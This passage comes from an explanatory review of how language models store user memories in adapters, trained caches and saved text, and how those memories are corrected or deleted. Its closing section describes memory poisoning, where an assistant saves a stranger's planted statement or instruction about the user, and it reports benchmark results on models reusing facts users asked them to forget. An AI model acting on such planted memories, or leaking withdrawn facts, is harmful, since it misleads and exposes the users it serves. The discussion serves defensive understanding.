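Detaching the adapter restores the original model, but not what the adapter had stored from Ana's earlier sessions. TMEM trains only on the newest pairs, and if that training overwrites an older fact, the text that could restore it is gone. $A$ also reduces every input to an adapted matrix to six numbers, so two facts with similar sets of six numbers will interfere with each other.

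The damage a low-rank adapter does to general ability depends on its rank and the length of training. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2-7B on programming and mathematics, then tested it on common sense and school science. After training on 20 billion tokens of code, the model scored 61.7% on those tests with a rank-256 adapter and 54.5% with all its weights trained. The adapter also learned less, solving 22% of the programming problems compared with 26% for full training. Adapters with higher ranks learned more and forgot more. In mathematics, a rank-256 adapter forgot almost as much as full training did.

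Longer training makes forgetting worse, as Biderman and colleagues also found. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) reports that an ordinary adapter kept improving at mathematics until about the twelfth pass over the data, but by then it had lost 5.5 points outside mathematics. This is a problem for an adapter used as memory, because the most reliable way to make one recall a phone number was to train it for hundreds of passes.

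Lu and colleagues found much smaller losses after a model had read one book. Qwen3-1.7B-Base scored 60.4% on the MMLU exam before the book, 59.8% after training with TempLoRA and 60.2% with Locas. With about 14,000 questions, each score has a margin of error of 0.8 points, so both differences could be due to chance. But a book is continuous text, and the model learned very little from LoCoMo's dialogues with either method, so the losses may be small because the training changed the model little.

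### Updating only a few memory slots

Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, tested a case closer to a conversation. They taught a model with 1.3 billion weights 1,000 trivia facts, one at a time. Each training batch contained only paraphrases of a single fact. Afterwards they measured how well the model still answered other questions, from Natural Questions:

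| Method | Loss of F1 score on Natural Questions |
|---|---|
| Training all the weights | 89% |
| LoRA | 71% |
| Sparse memory fine-tuning | 11% |

LoRA again forgot less than full training but still lost most of what the test measured. Lin and colleagues avoided this by changing very few parameters for each fact. They replaced one feed-forward network with a table of a million slots, each with a trainable key and value. For every token, the model performs four separate lookups, each selecting the 32 slots whose keys match best, and combines their values.

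Some slots serve general purposes such as grammar, and changing those would do harm. The method therefore scores every slot $i$ by

$$\frac{c(i)}{\sum_j c(j)} \cdot \log\frac{N+1}{n(i)+1}$$

where $c(i)$ counts how often the current batch uses the slot, and $n(i)$ is the number of ordinary text batches, out of $N = 1{,}000$, that also use it. A slot that appears in all 1,000 gets a score of zero. Only the 500 slots with the highest scores change. In one example, 25 slots were enough to store how long a swimmer's ban had lasted.

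The 71% and 11% overstate the difference somewhat. The sparse method used plain gradient descent (SGD), while the other two used AdamW, which adapts the step size for each weight. With SGD, the LoRA run that learned the most lost only about a third of its score on Natural Questions, but even that run learned fewer of the new facts. Lin and colleagues report that the sparse method still forgot less when all three used AdamW. The base model's F1 score was also only about 14 out of 100, so a 71% loss is about 10 points.

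The method needs a model with a memory table, which most models don't have. In *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues (2026) replaced three feed-forward networks in the already trained Qwen2.5-0.5B with memory tables. This damaged the model at first, so they had to train the new tables on general instructions before teaching it any facts. Sparse updates then caused less forgetting than training all the weights, but Goyal and colleagues didn't compare them with LoRA.

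Neither study tested conversations. Lin and colleagues say retrieval is the natural choice today for the kind of facts they used, but they hope sparse updates will be more useful for skills such as programming, where there may be no passage to look up.

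## Turning a context into weights

A model with Ana's messages in its window can usually answer questions about them. Context distillation trains a copy of that model to give the same answers without the messages. This takes minutes per document, so researchers have trained a second network that reads a document and produces an adapter in under a second. On single paragraphs, a model with such an adapter was about four fifths as accurate as a model with the full text in its window, but on two of three tests with longer documents it was only about half as accurate.

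### A teacher with the text and a student without it

In context distillation, the teacher and the student are the same model. The teacher gets a text $c$ and a question $x$. The student gets only the question and has an adapter $\Delta$, and training adjusts the adapter until the student's predictions match the teacher's:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{(x,y)}\sum_t D_{\text{KL}}\big(P(\cdot \mid c, x, y_{<t})\,\|\,P_\Delta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big), \qquad D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_v p(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

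Here $y$ is an answer, usually written by the teacher, $y_{<t}$ is the part before token $t$, and $v$ runs over all possible tokens. The loss is zero when the student's predictions exactly match those it would make with the text in its window.

This teaches more than next-word training on the raw text, partly because the student practises answering questions. In *Cartridges*, Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues (2025) trained a small memory on the raw text of a financial report. The model could then recite the report almost perfectly but did poorly on other kinds of questions about it.

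The probabilities also contain more information than a single written answer. Suppose someone asks what Ana might like for dinner. The model gives "satay" a probability of 10% without her messages and 0.1% with them. If the teacher answers "soup", next-word training makes "soup" more likely and all other dishes less likely, whether or not they contain peanuts. Distillation lowers the probability of "satay" in particular, even though the answer never mentions it.

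Models trained on the same generated conversations scored 33.5 chrF on a translation test with distillation and 24.9 with next-word training. chrF measures how many short strings of characters a translation shares with the reference. On questions about patient records, distillation scored 3.7 percentage points higher.

The student also learns the teacher's mistakes, such as overlooking Ana's allergy in a long transcript. Distillation doesn't always help. In Back and colleagues' experiments, training Llama-3.1-8B's adapter to imitate a model that had the text in its context raised its score on stories by 2 points but lowered its score on multiple-choice questions by 12.

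### A network that writes the adapter

Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026), in *Doc-to-LoRA*, trained a second network, called a hypernetwork, to do the distillation in one pass. The unchanged language model reads the document and produces a list of numbers for every token at every layer. The hypernetwork uses attention to condense each layer's lists into eight, however long the document is, and turns each of the eight into a row of $A$ and a column of $B$. This produces a rank-8 adapter on one feed-forward matrix per layer. The whole adapter takes up about 5 MB for Gemma-2-2B, which has an 8,000-token window.

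The hypernetwork has 309 million weights. It was trained on about 3.2 million passages, most with ten generated questions each, to minimize the average distillation loss across the whole set. It splits a long document into chunks, makes an adapter for each and stacks them, so three chunks give a combined adapter of rank 24. As with Back and colleagues' split adapters, no step connects events in different chunks.

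The table compares Doc-to-LoRA with ordinary distillation, which trained a new adapter for each document on 20 or 25 generated questions. The last two columns give the score as a percentage of the full-text score.

| Test | Full text, ROUGE-L | Doc-to-LoRA | Ordinary distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (facts in a paragraph) | 86.9 | 82.5 | 68.9 |
| DROP (counting and comparing) | 45.4 | 65.5 | 50.4 |
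| ROPES (applying background knowledge) | 74.6 | 90.6 | 77.6 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA (long) | 33.9 | 85.7 | 74.5 |
| MultiFieldQA (long) | 39.4 | 48.1 | 52.8 |
| QASPER (long, research papers) | 38.4 | 53.4 | 48.0 |

These percentages include whatever the model could answer without any memory. In another SQuAD test, the model's answers contained 18.5% of the reference text with no memory, 74.0% with the adapter and 88.6% with the passage. The adapter thus provided 79% of the improvement that the passage did, far more than most adapters in the earlier sections did. But a SQuAD passage is only a paragraph, and the hypernetwork had trained on questions from SQuAD, DROP and ROPES. Training without those questions barely changed the results on SQuAD and ROPES but lowered the DROP figure to 57.4.

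The long documents had up to 32,000 tokens, while the longest training example had 2,344. On MultiFieldQA and QASPER, Doc-to-LoRA reached only about half the full-text scores, even though cutting documents to fit Gemma's window had lowered those scores. The better result on 2WikiMultihopQA may partly reflect Gemma's prior knowledge, since the questions are about Wikipedia facts. With Mistral-7B, neither Doc-to-LoRA nor ordinary distillation did much better on long documents than no memory, and Charakorn and colleagues have no explanation for this.

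The researchers tested Doc-to-LoRA on recalling one sentence, such as "The special magic number is 0042", hidden in irrelevant text. It recalled the number almost perfectly from up to 40,000 tokens, five times Gemma's context window, after training on texts of at most 256 tokens. However, they trained a separate hypernetwork for this test, always with the same question they later asked, so it had learned which detail to extract and had to store only four digits.

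### Speed, training cost and side effects

Doc-to-LoRA took 0.2 seconds to store a document from 2WikiMultihopQA, while ordinary distillation with 25 questions took 465 seconds. To answer questions afterwards, Gemma needed over 12 GB of extra memory with 128,000 tokens of text in its window, compared with under 50 MB for the adapter.

Training the hypernetwork took about five days on eight H200 processors, or 960 processor-hours, not counting the compute used to generate its training data. Distilling about 7,400 documents one by one would take the same processor time. A developer with many users would quickly pass that number of documents, but would have to train a new hypernetwork whenever the language model changed.

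The adapters can also worsen answers to questions unrelated to the document. Charakorn and colleagues made an adapter from only the sentence "You are a useful assistant." and then asked Gemma SQuAD questions without the passages. Its score fell from 20.1 to 9.6, whereas with an adapter made by ordinary distillation it was 21.1. The hypernetwork was trained only on questions about the document it had just been given, so it probably learned to make adapters that cause the model to treat every question as being about that document. This would be a serious problem for Ana, because most of her questions have nothing to do with her history. The researchers suggest adding unrelated questions to the training data.

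*Internalizer* (2026) applies the idea to a much larger model, DeepSeek v4 Flash, which has 284 billion weights. With an adapter made from an unseen document of up to 4,096 tokens, the model predicted 84.9% of the document's tokens correctly, about 22 percentage points more than without the adapter. This score is teacher-forced, meaning the model was given the correct preceding tokens for each prediction. If errors were independent, a model with that accuracy would reproduce 20 tokens in a row only about 4% of the time. The developers present the network as a basis for further training and have not yet tested it on real tasks.

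### Cartridges and the border between the two memories

Eyuboglu and colleagues keep the distillation loss but train a key-value cache, which they call a cartridge, instead of an adapter. A cartridge has room for a chosen number of tokens, such as 2,048, however long the text is. Training adjusts its keys and values directly, starting from a copy of the cache for the beginning of the text. On patient records, this initialization led to 55.3% accuracy, compared with 29.9% for random initialization.

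The training data comes from a process called self-study. The model reads a chunk of 512 to 4,096 tokens and generates a conversation with itself about it, starting with a question, a request for a summary or some other prompt. Short chunks make the teacher less likely to overlook something and allow training on texts longer than the context window. But the teacher never sees two distant passages together, so its responses can't show how they connect.

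On average across the benchmarks, cartridges matched the full text's performance with 38.6 times less memory. At that rate, the 13 GB cache for a 100,000-token history with Llama-3.1-8B would shrink to about 340 MB. A cartridge also held a 484,000-token textbook of Kalamang, a language with few speakers, although Llama's window has only 128,000 tokens. Llama translated as well with the cartridge as with a 60,000-token selection of the relevant parts in its window.

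A cartridge meets the definition of parametric memory used here, because it consists of trained numbers added to the model and the source text never enters the input. Charakorn and colleagues, however, write that a trained cache doesn't put the information into the model's weights. A separate training procedure produces the cartridge, and Huang, Xie and colleagues consider that difference from an ordinary cache decisive. In use, though, a cartridge behaves like text. It takes up places in the cache, the model attends to it, and a developer can put two cartridges side by side without retraining. With cartridges for two companies' annual reports, the model answered questions that required both reports better than it did with either cartridge alone.

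A cartridge also does less damage to the model's general abilities than a LoRA adapter, because it leaves the feed-forward weights unchanged. When the researchers increased the adapter's size from 0.15 to 1.06 GB, the model's MMLU score fell from 54.7 to 45.3. With cartridges of about the same sizes, the score fell only from 54.7 to 54.3. At about 0.6 GB, the cartridge also scored 4.5 points higher than the adapter on the Kalamang test.

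The main drawback is the training time, about 30 minutes on eight H100 processors (four processor-hours) for an 8-billion-weight Llama. Zhou and colleagues measured 8.7 seconds per question with a full history, so four hours would be enough to answer about 1,650 questions that way. A law firm may ask that many about its files, but Ana's next message will make her cartridge out of date long before she does.

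### Histories that change

None of these methods has a rule for handling a later message that contradicts an earlier one. *DPPM* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds such a rule to Doc-to-LoRA and leaves the hypernetwork unchanged. The hypernetwork's first half turns each segment of a user's history into a vector $q_t$, two small trained modules combine the vectors, and the second half turns the result into a single adapter.

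One module takes a weighted average of all segments, so an old segment can count as much as a new one and doesn't fade through repeated rewriting. But the average doesn't depend on the order of the segments, so it can't be used to tell whether Ana moved from Lisbon to Porto or from Porto to Lisbon.

The other module processes the segments in order and updates a matrix $S$:

$$S_t = S_{t-1} + k_t\big(\beta_t \odot (q_t - S_{t-1}^\top k_t)\big)^\top$$

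The key $k_t$ has length one and depends on the content of the segment. Before the update, the matrix returns $S_{t-1}^\top k_t$ for that key, and the update writes only the difference between $q_t$ and this value. The gate $\beta_t$, a list of numbers between 0 and 1, sets how much of the difference to write. If all of them are 1, the updated matrix returns exactly $q_t$ for that key. In that case, if Ana's messages from March and May had the same key, Porto would replace Lisbon, whereas SKIM would average the two.

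The table shows accuracy with Qwen3-4B on two tests of whether a model takes a user's preferences into account.

| Memory | PersonaMem-v2 | PrefEval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.5 | 37.7 |
| Doc-to-LoRA, used directly | 24.9 | 30.1 |
| Rolling summary | 29.2 | 40.5 |
| Ten retrieved passages | 32.5 | 58.0 |
| Mem0 | 30.5 | 75.5 |
| Full history | 33.0 | 45.3 |
| RPMem (an adapter updated after each session) | 45.7 | 82.5 |
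| DPPM | 54.2 | 86.8 |
| Correct facts about the user, from annotations | 61.1 | 93.5 |

DPPM beat every text memory by a wide margin, the reverse of Fan and colleagues' ranking. But the comparison is uneven, because Chen and colleagues trained DPPM separately for each benchmark, on 18,527 examples from PersonaMem-v2 and 7,380 from PrefEval, while the text memories apparently had no such training. DPPM may therefore have learned which ways of applying preferences score well on these benchmarks, as well as how to store preferences. It can't have just memorised the answers, because the test users in PersonaMem-v2 and the test topics in PrefEval were new. The main comparison doesn't include a model trained on the same examples and given the history in its context window.

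The last row also suggests that text is still worth considering. Given the right facts about the user, the same model did better than DPPM on both tests, so the text memories seem to fail mostly at finding or selecting those facts.

The comparison with RPMem is fairer, because the researchers gave it the same frozen encoder as DPPM. DPPM beat RPMem by 8 points on PersonaMem-v2 and 4 on PrefEval. Using both modules scored 4 points higher than the better single module on PersonaMem-v2, but less than 1 point higher on PrefEval. Doc-to-LoRA by itself did worse than no memory, which fits the finding that its adapters worsened answers to unrelated questions.

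### Google's sleep framework

Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Need Sleep*, use distillation to move recent knowledge from one part of a model to another. Their paper appeared in June, and Google Research's *The sleep framework* introduced the method to a wider audience on 27 October. The model has a chain of feed-forward blocks, some of which update often and others rarely. When a fast block is due for an update that could erase what it holds, the system stops taking input and goes through these steps:

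1. It computes the update without applying it.
2. It adds a new low-rank module to the next slower block.
3. It trains only this module, so that the model with the update and the module behaves like the model before the update.
4. It applies the update and clears the fast block's own added modules for reuse.

The teacher here is the model's earlier state, not a model with a text in its context window. The slow block's existing weights stay frozen, which protects older knowledge, but the block gains parameters each time. In a second phase, called dreaming, the model writes its own training texts, and reinforcement learning rewards the texts that improve its answers.

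In one test, the researchers had a model learn 200 SQuAD passages and then answer 974 questions without them.

| Method | Correct answers, % |
|---|---|
| No training on the passages | 31.9 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 32.0 |
| Sleep without dreaming | 36.2 |
| SEAL, an earlier method with self-written training texts | 43.2 |
| Full sleep framework | 46.2 |

Most of the gain came from the texts the model wrote itself. Moving knowledge into slower weights added only about 4 points over ordinary fine-tuning. With 974 questions, each score has a margin of error of about 3 points, so the lead over SEAL is also small. SEAL causes forgetting when applied repeatedly, and this test used only one round of training.

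In a more relevant test, models learned two unfamiliar languages, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other. A model that kept the lessons only in its context did much worse than when it learned each language separately. With three stages of consolidation, the sleep model nearly matched its scores for learning them separately. Cartridges and ordinary fine-tuning each did worse than the context alone on at least one of the languages. The framework seems to reduce forgetting, but the sequence had only two languages, and none of these tests involves a user correcting an earlier statement.

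### Does a context already change the weights?

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, prove that reading a context has the same effect as a low-rank change to the model's weights. Take one block of a model, made up of attention and a feed-forward network. For the last token of a question, let $a$ be the output of attention without the context and $a_C$ the output with it. Let $W$ be the first feed-forward matrix. The smallest change that replaces the context is

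$$\Delta W = \frac{W(a_C - a)\,a^\top}{\|a\|^2}$$

To check this, multiply by $a$. Since $a^\top a = \|a\|^2$, the result is

$$(W + \Delta W)\,a = Wa + W(a_C - a) = Wa_C$$

so the rest of the network gets exactly the same input as it would with the context. $\Delta W$ has rank one. It is also the formula for a ROME edit with the key $a$ and the value $Wa_C$, if all directions count equally, although ROME edits the second feed-forward matrix. In blocks that also add their input to their output, as real models do, the context changes a vector as well as the matrix. Innocenti and Achour (2025), in *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, extend the result to every token position, to later blocks and to blocks with normalisation.

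The model never computes the matrix $\Delta W$, and its weights don't change. A developer who wants to save $\Delta W$ must first run the model with the context to get $a_C$. The theorem restates a change in a layer's input as a change in its weights, so it also holds for untrained networks and other architectures. It therefore isn't evidence that the model has stored anything from the context.

The change also depends on the question, and even on each token of the answer. Like a ROME edit, the change computed for one question would also affect other questions with a similar $a$, regardless of what the context should have added for them. Dherin and colleagues acknowledge that, in general, no single fixed change can reproduce a context exactly.

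A fixed change can still be a good approximation. The researchers computed the exact changes for up to 100 inputs and found the single matrix that best fitted them all. The more inputs they used, the better this matrix worked on new ones. They tested this only on a one-block model that had learned to fit straight-line relationships, not on language. Context distillation makes the same compromise on real text by training one adapter to work across many questions. The theorem explains why some error should remain but not how large it will be.

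### Engram

Some of the researchers behind this work now sell it through Engram, a company founded in 2025 that trains models on a customer's documents and conversations. According to AI Engineer's *Engram*, the company has raised $98 million and is working with Notion and the legal AI company Harvey, while its project with Microsoft is still a pilot. Its founders include Sabri Eyuboglu, who co-led the work on cartridges, Dan Biderman, first author of the study of how much LoRA learns and forgets, and Jessy Lin, first author of the study of sparse memory updates.

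In *Memory and Continual Learning*, an interview on the website of Sequoia Capital, one of the company's investors, Biderman says that a model trained this way can use 100 times fewer tokens because it no longer has to search for and reread an organization's files. His example, an answer that takes 100 tokens instead of 100,000, would be a 1,000-fold reduction. He gives no measurements for either figure. The published 38.6-fold saving from cartridges predates the company and is a reduction in cache size, not in the tokens an agent uses to search an organization's files.

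Biderman also says that the method is easiest to use with open models because it needs access to the weights, and that storing constantly changing facts is challenging. Engram's research with Harvey combines trained memory with structured notes and document search.

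## Memory in deployed assistants, and how it is corrected or deleted

ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini remember their users by saving text and placing some of it in the context window. Their makers' documentation does not suggest that any of them writes one person's history into a model's weights. Users can read and correct much of this text, but a fact is often stored in several places, and deleting one copy leaves the others. Asking the assistant to forget something is also not equivalent to deleting it. In roughly a tenth to a quarter of the tests in a July 2026 benchmark, models reused information that a user had asked them to forget.

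### Saved notes, generated profiles and search

ChatGPT's memory began in April 2024 as a list of notes that ChatGPT wrote only during conversations, usually after a strong cue such as "remember". Many of the notes went out of date. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, which announced the current system in June 2026, a background process now goes through past chats and rewrites what ChatGPT remembers. OpenAI also calls this process dreaming, but it is closer to a recursive summary than to the dreaming phase of Google's sleep framework, which trains the model. In one example, a note that the user is going to Singapore in July becomes a note that the user went there in July 2026. Ana's move needs the same kind of update, with Porto recorded as her current home and Lisbon as a past home with a date.

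ChatGPT can also use custom instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* explains that users can read and correct a summary of what it remembers, or switch to the older list and delete individual notes. The summary leaves out some details. A list of sources may appear below an answer, but it may not include everything that shaped the answer.

Claude used to summarise a user's chats once a day. Since August 2026 it has saved a short file on each topic during the conversation, and users can open, edit or delete these files, as Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* describes. On paid plans, Claude can also search past chats by retrieval, and users can see the search in the conversation.

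Claude would save Ana's move but would not save her peanut allergy by default. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* lists health among the sensitive topics that Claude saves only if the user turns on a setting. The setting doesn't apply to earlier messages, so if Ana turned it on in July, she would have to mention the allergy again for Claude to save it. Claude might still find her June message, but only if it searched for it.

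Gemini combines notes that users ask it to save, past chats, and data from Google services such as Gmail and Photos. *Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026) explains that a user's emails and photos often exceed the model's million-token window by orders of magnitude. The system therefore searches them and puts only the relevant pieces into the window, a method Google calls context packing. Users can edit or delete the saved notes. In November 2026, Tom's Guide reported that Gemini had added a memory summary that users can change (*Google Gemini now lets you see everything it remembers about you*).

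Venkatachary gives specific examples of what can go wrong. Gemini may suggest an anniversary dinner with a partner the user has left, or recommend a steakhouse a week after the user said they don't usually eat steak. It can also attribute a relative's tastes to the user. Ana could therefore correct her address and still get a recommendation for a restaurant in Lisbon.

### Do any of them train on one person's history?

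All three companies describe memory as something the assistant looks up or receives with the question. The controls fit this description, since a user's correction to one of Claude's files takes effect in the next conversation, whereas a memory in the weights would need an edit or more training each time. Users can also copy and paste their memories from one company's assistant to another. Google's *Gemini launches new personalisation features in the UK* describes asking another assistant for a summary of the user's preferences and pasting the reply into Gemini.

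Users' conversations can still affect the weights of the shared models. For personal accounts, OpenAI may use chats and remembered information to improve its models if the user has left the relevant setting on. Venkatachary writes that Google trains on prompts and responses, and on the summaries, excerpts and inferences used to produce those responses, but not directly on a user's Gmail inbox or photo library. If Gemini used a line from Ana's lease to answer her question, that line could become training data. Anthropic's two memory pages don't discuss model training.

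This training changes one model for everybody, so it isn't a personal memory, and Ana couldn't rely on that model to know her address. It still matters for deletion, because removing a note from a list doesn't undo earlier training. OpenAI and Google don't explain in these documents how they handle that case.

Harvey, the legal AI company that works with Engram on trained memory, also chose text for its own product. Harvey's *Memory is Here* (2026) describes memories as standing instructions, such as to keep emails to a particular client's top lawyer under 150 words. A card shows the user what Harvey has saved, and answers cite the memories they use as they cite other sources. Users can search, edit or delete their memories. Harvey says it never uses individual memories to train AI models. According to Harvey's *Your Preferences, Committed to Memory*, memories cover how a lawyer likes to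 work and not the details of clients or projects, so they are a much narrower record than Ana's.

### MemOps: remembering, updating and forgetting

Most memory benchmarks only check the final answer. Hao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MemOps*, instead test what a system does when a user adds, changes or withdraws information. They distinguish four basic operations:

- Remember: the user states a fact for the first time.
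- Update: a new value replaces an old one, as Porto replaces Lisbon.
- Forget: the user withdraws one value, and the system should stop using it but keep related facts. One test withdraws a temporary login credential and checks that a separate fact is still available.
- Reflect: the system draws a conclusion from several clues without going beyond them.

A fifth category combines several of these over time. The benchmark has 403 generated conversations and 2,006 questions. Some questions require the system to identify the message that changed the memory, others to state the current value, and others to use that value, for example to fill in a form. Each question comes in two settings. In one, the system gets only the relevant conversation, about 2,600 tokens. In the other, the researchers scatter the conversation's three parts through unrelated chats, for a total of about 61,000 tokens, and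 add misleading passages on similar topics.

Two columns of the results table are error rates, so lower is better, and some scores are as low as 1.6%. Leakage is how often a system reuses a value it should have forgotten, and stale value is how often it uses an outdated one. The table shows both beside the percentage of correct answers. The last column covers questions about the order in which a memory changed, such as where Ana lived first and where she moved.

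| System | Correct answers | Leakage (error) | Stale value (error) | Order of changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven models, relevant conversation only | 79.0–91.6 | 9.5–26.5 | 2.9–7.5 | 74.4–92.7 |
| Seven models, full history | 66.3–80.8 | 11.6–26.8 | 1.6–3.9 | 20.7–59.8 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, full history | 79.8 | 25.0 | 2.9 | 46.3 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, retrieved sessions | 84.5 | 24.7 | 4.2 | 54.9 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, retrieved single turns | 61.8 | 19.5 | 13.6 | 7.3 |
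| MemOS | 78.5 | 22.0 | 5.2 | 43.9 |
| Mem0 | 54.3 | 13.5 | 10.2 | 8.5 |
| Temp-LoRA | 16.2 | 16.5 | 23.8 | 1.2 |

Models given the full history seldom used an outdated value, but they far more often leaked values they had been asked to forget. This makes sense because an update supplies a new answer, whereas a request to forget only leaves the old value in the window. The length of the history doesn't seem to be the cause, because GPT-4.1-mini leaked about as often with only the relevant conversation as with the full history. Hao and colleagues suggest that models sometimes recount the evidence in detail, including what they should suppress. Some questions ask about the request to forget, so a thorough answer may count as a leak, and the rate in ordinary use could be lower.

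A low leak rate is also weak evidence that a memory system works well, because an assistant with no memory would never leak. Mem0 leaked less than MemOS, but it got nearly half of all questions wrong.

Retrieving whole sessions scored 4.7 points higher than giving GPT-4.1-mini every session, a difference that is probably too large to be chance with 2,006 questions. Retrieving single turns worked much worse, especially for updates, where accuracy fell from 82.1% to 51.9%. A message like "Actually, make that Porto" can't be understood without the messages around it. Hao and colleagues found a similar weakness in Mem0, which located the right session but returned short facts without their order or context. *Beyond Memory Construction* (Cai, Deng and colleagues, 2026) also found that Mem0 stored less and answered worse when several LongMemEval sessions were joined into longer ones.

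MemOS stores longer passages that stay close to the original dialogue. MemTensor, the company behind MemOS, employs most of the researchers who built the benchmark, which is a reason for some caution about MemOS's lead over Mem0. But the same researchers report that ordinary session retrieval beat MemOS by 6 points.

With a full history, the best model correctly answered only about 60% of the questions about the order of changes. The scores in that column are all consistent with a set of 82 questions, so each has a margin of error of up to 11 points. The drop from the shorter setting is still too large to be chance for all seven models.

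Temp-LoRA, which trains an adapter on the conversation as it happens, was the only parametric memory in the test, and it did far worse than everything else. However, it trains on raw text, which also gave poor recall in most earlier experiments, and Hao and colleagues don't name the model Temp-LoRA ran on. The result is a reason to be wary of Temp-LoRA, but it is weak evidence about adapters trained on questions and answers. GPT-4o, one of the models tested, also judged the leaks and other errors, and Hao and colleagues acknowledge that the judging was somewhat unstable. Several of the tested models are now old.

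### Removing Lisbon from text

Suppose Ana wants the assistant to use Porto as her home and to delete her Lisbon address. A transcript needs no correction, since it contains both cities in order and the model only has to pick the later one. To delete Lisbon, she has to find and delete every message that mentions it, because telling the assistant to forget Lisbon only adds another message.

A summary is easier to correct because she can change one line. But the summary may have the wrong city to begin with, and a correction doesn't always last. If the system writes a new summary from old chats, it could put Lisbon back because of her March message. The same can happen in ChatGPT when a user turns memory off and on again, since it may create new memories from chats still in the history.

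The products also keep separate copies:

- In ChatGPT, deleting a chat doesn't necessarily delete a saved note made from it. To remove a fact, OpenAI tells users to delete the note and the original chat, and to check the summary, archived chats, files and connected apps. The option "Don't mention this again" only reduces future references. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted notes for up to 30 days.
- In Claude, memory files outlast the chats they came from. The older daily summary worked the other way and dropped information from deleted chats. Ana would now have to delete both the chat and the file, or reset the entire memory.
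- In Gemini, Google tells users to delete every chat that contains the fact and also to disconnect the app it came from. If Ana only disconnected Gmail, Gemini could still find Lisbon in an old chat. If she deletes an email, it may take days for Gemini's answers to change.

All three offer a temporary or incognito chat that doesn't add to memory, but they don't delete the text immediately. Google, for example, keeps temporary chats for up to 72 hours, according to its *Gemini adds Temporary Chats and new personalization features*.

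### Removing Lisbon from weights

Knowledge editing can replace Lisbon with Porto in a direct question and still leave consequences of the old address unchanged. Deleting an edit is harder than it sounds when others came after it. In the earlier example of two edits in sequence, the keys overlapped, with $k_1 \cdot k_2 = 0.8$, and ROME adjusted the second edit to allow for the first. If a developer now subtracts the first edit, $d_1k_1^\top$, the layer adds

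$$k_1 \to 0.8\,d_2 - 0.64\,d_1, \qquad k_2 \to d_2 - 0.8\,d_1$$

to its output. The second fact was exact before the deletion and is now wrong by $0.8d_1$. The deleted fact has also left a trace at its own key, with the sign reversed. To remove it cleanly, the developer has to return to the original weights and redo all the other edits, which requires a record of them. SKIM keeps such a record, so it can drop one pair and solve again. GRACE can delete an entry from its codebook without touching the model's weights.

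An adapter is the easiest parametric memory to delete as a whole. If Ana has her own adapter and nobody has merged it into the model, deleting the file removes everything it stored about her. Removing only Lisbon is much harder, because the same small matrices hold all her facts. Further training on "Porto" makes Porto more likely but needn't erase Lisbon. The reliable method is to train a new adapter from scratch on a history without Lisbon. This requires a saved history, so a developer who uses TMEM would have to keep a separate copy of each conversation.

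A developer could instead train one adapter per conversation and delete the one from March. But Ana probably mentions Lisbon again in May when she talks about the move, so the May adapter may store it too. Splitting a text among adapters also lowered accuracy on long stories.

Research on machine unlearning looks for ways to remove particular information from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. Hao and colleagues cite two of the field's benchmarks, TOFU and MUSE, for the requirement that forgetting must remove the chosen value and leave unrelated ones alone. They consider memory in the weights poorly suited to this because its contents are hard to see and control separately. Cai and colleagues likewise consider such memory resource-intensive to update and hard to control and interpret. Both judgments appear in reviews of earlier work, and neither study measures how well unlearning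 removes one fact from a user's adapter. Temp-LoRA recalled too little to begin with for its results to show this.

A wrong answer about Lisbon wouldn't prove that the fact is gone either, because facts overwritten by later training can remain detectable in a model's probabilities. To check a deletion, a developer would have to compare the adapter with one trained without the fact.

### Reading a memory, and planting one

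An assistant that reads emails, web pages or shared documents reads text written by strangers. If it saves a stranger's false statement as a fact about Ana, or an instruction to treat her requests differently, that memory can affect conversations long after the original text has left the context window. Venkatachary reports that Google has made Gemini more resistant to prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in text that a model reads, but gives no figures. Similar errors can occur without an attacker. In one of his examples, Gemini infers from a receipt for heavy metal concert tickets that the user likes the music, when the tickets were a present for a brother.

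Text memories are easy to plant because the assistant writes them from whatever it reads, but they are also easy to audit. Ana would probably notice "Lives in Madrid" in a list of short files. Harvey's confirmation cards let users catch an error when the assistant saves it, and cited memories let them catch it when the assistant uses it. These checks are incomplete. ChatGPT's summary omits details, and Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* warns that the label for answers based on saved information sometimes appears by mistake.

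Storing memory in the weights wouldn't keep false statements out. TMEM and SKIM both store what the model selects from a conversation, so a planted sentence could end up in the training pairs or the edit. Nobody could then find it by reading the weights. An auditor would have to question the model and could still miss the planted fact, because recall can depend heavily on wording, as it did with GRACE. The fact could then appear in normal use. The developer can save the training text for checking, but that text is then another copy to delete.
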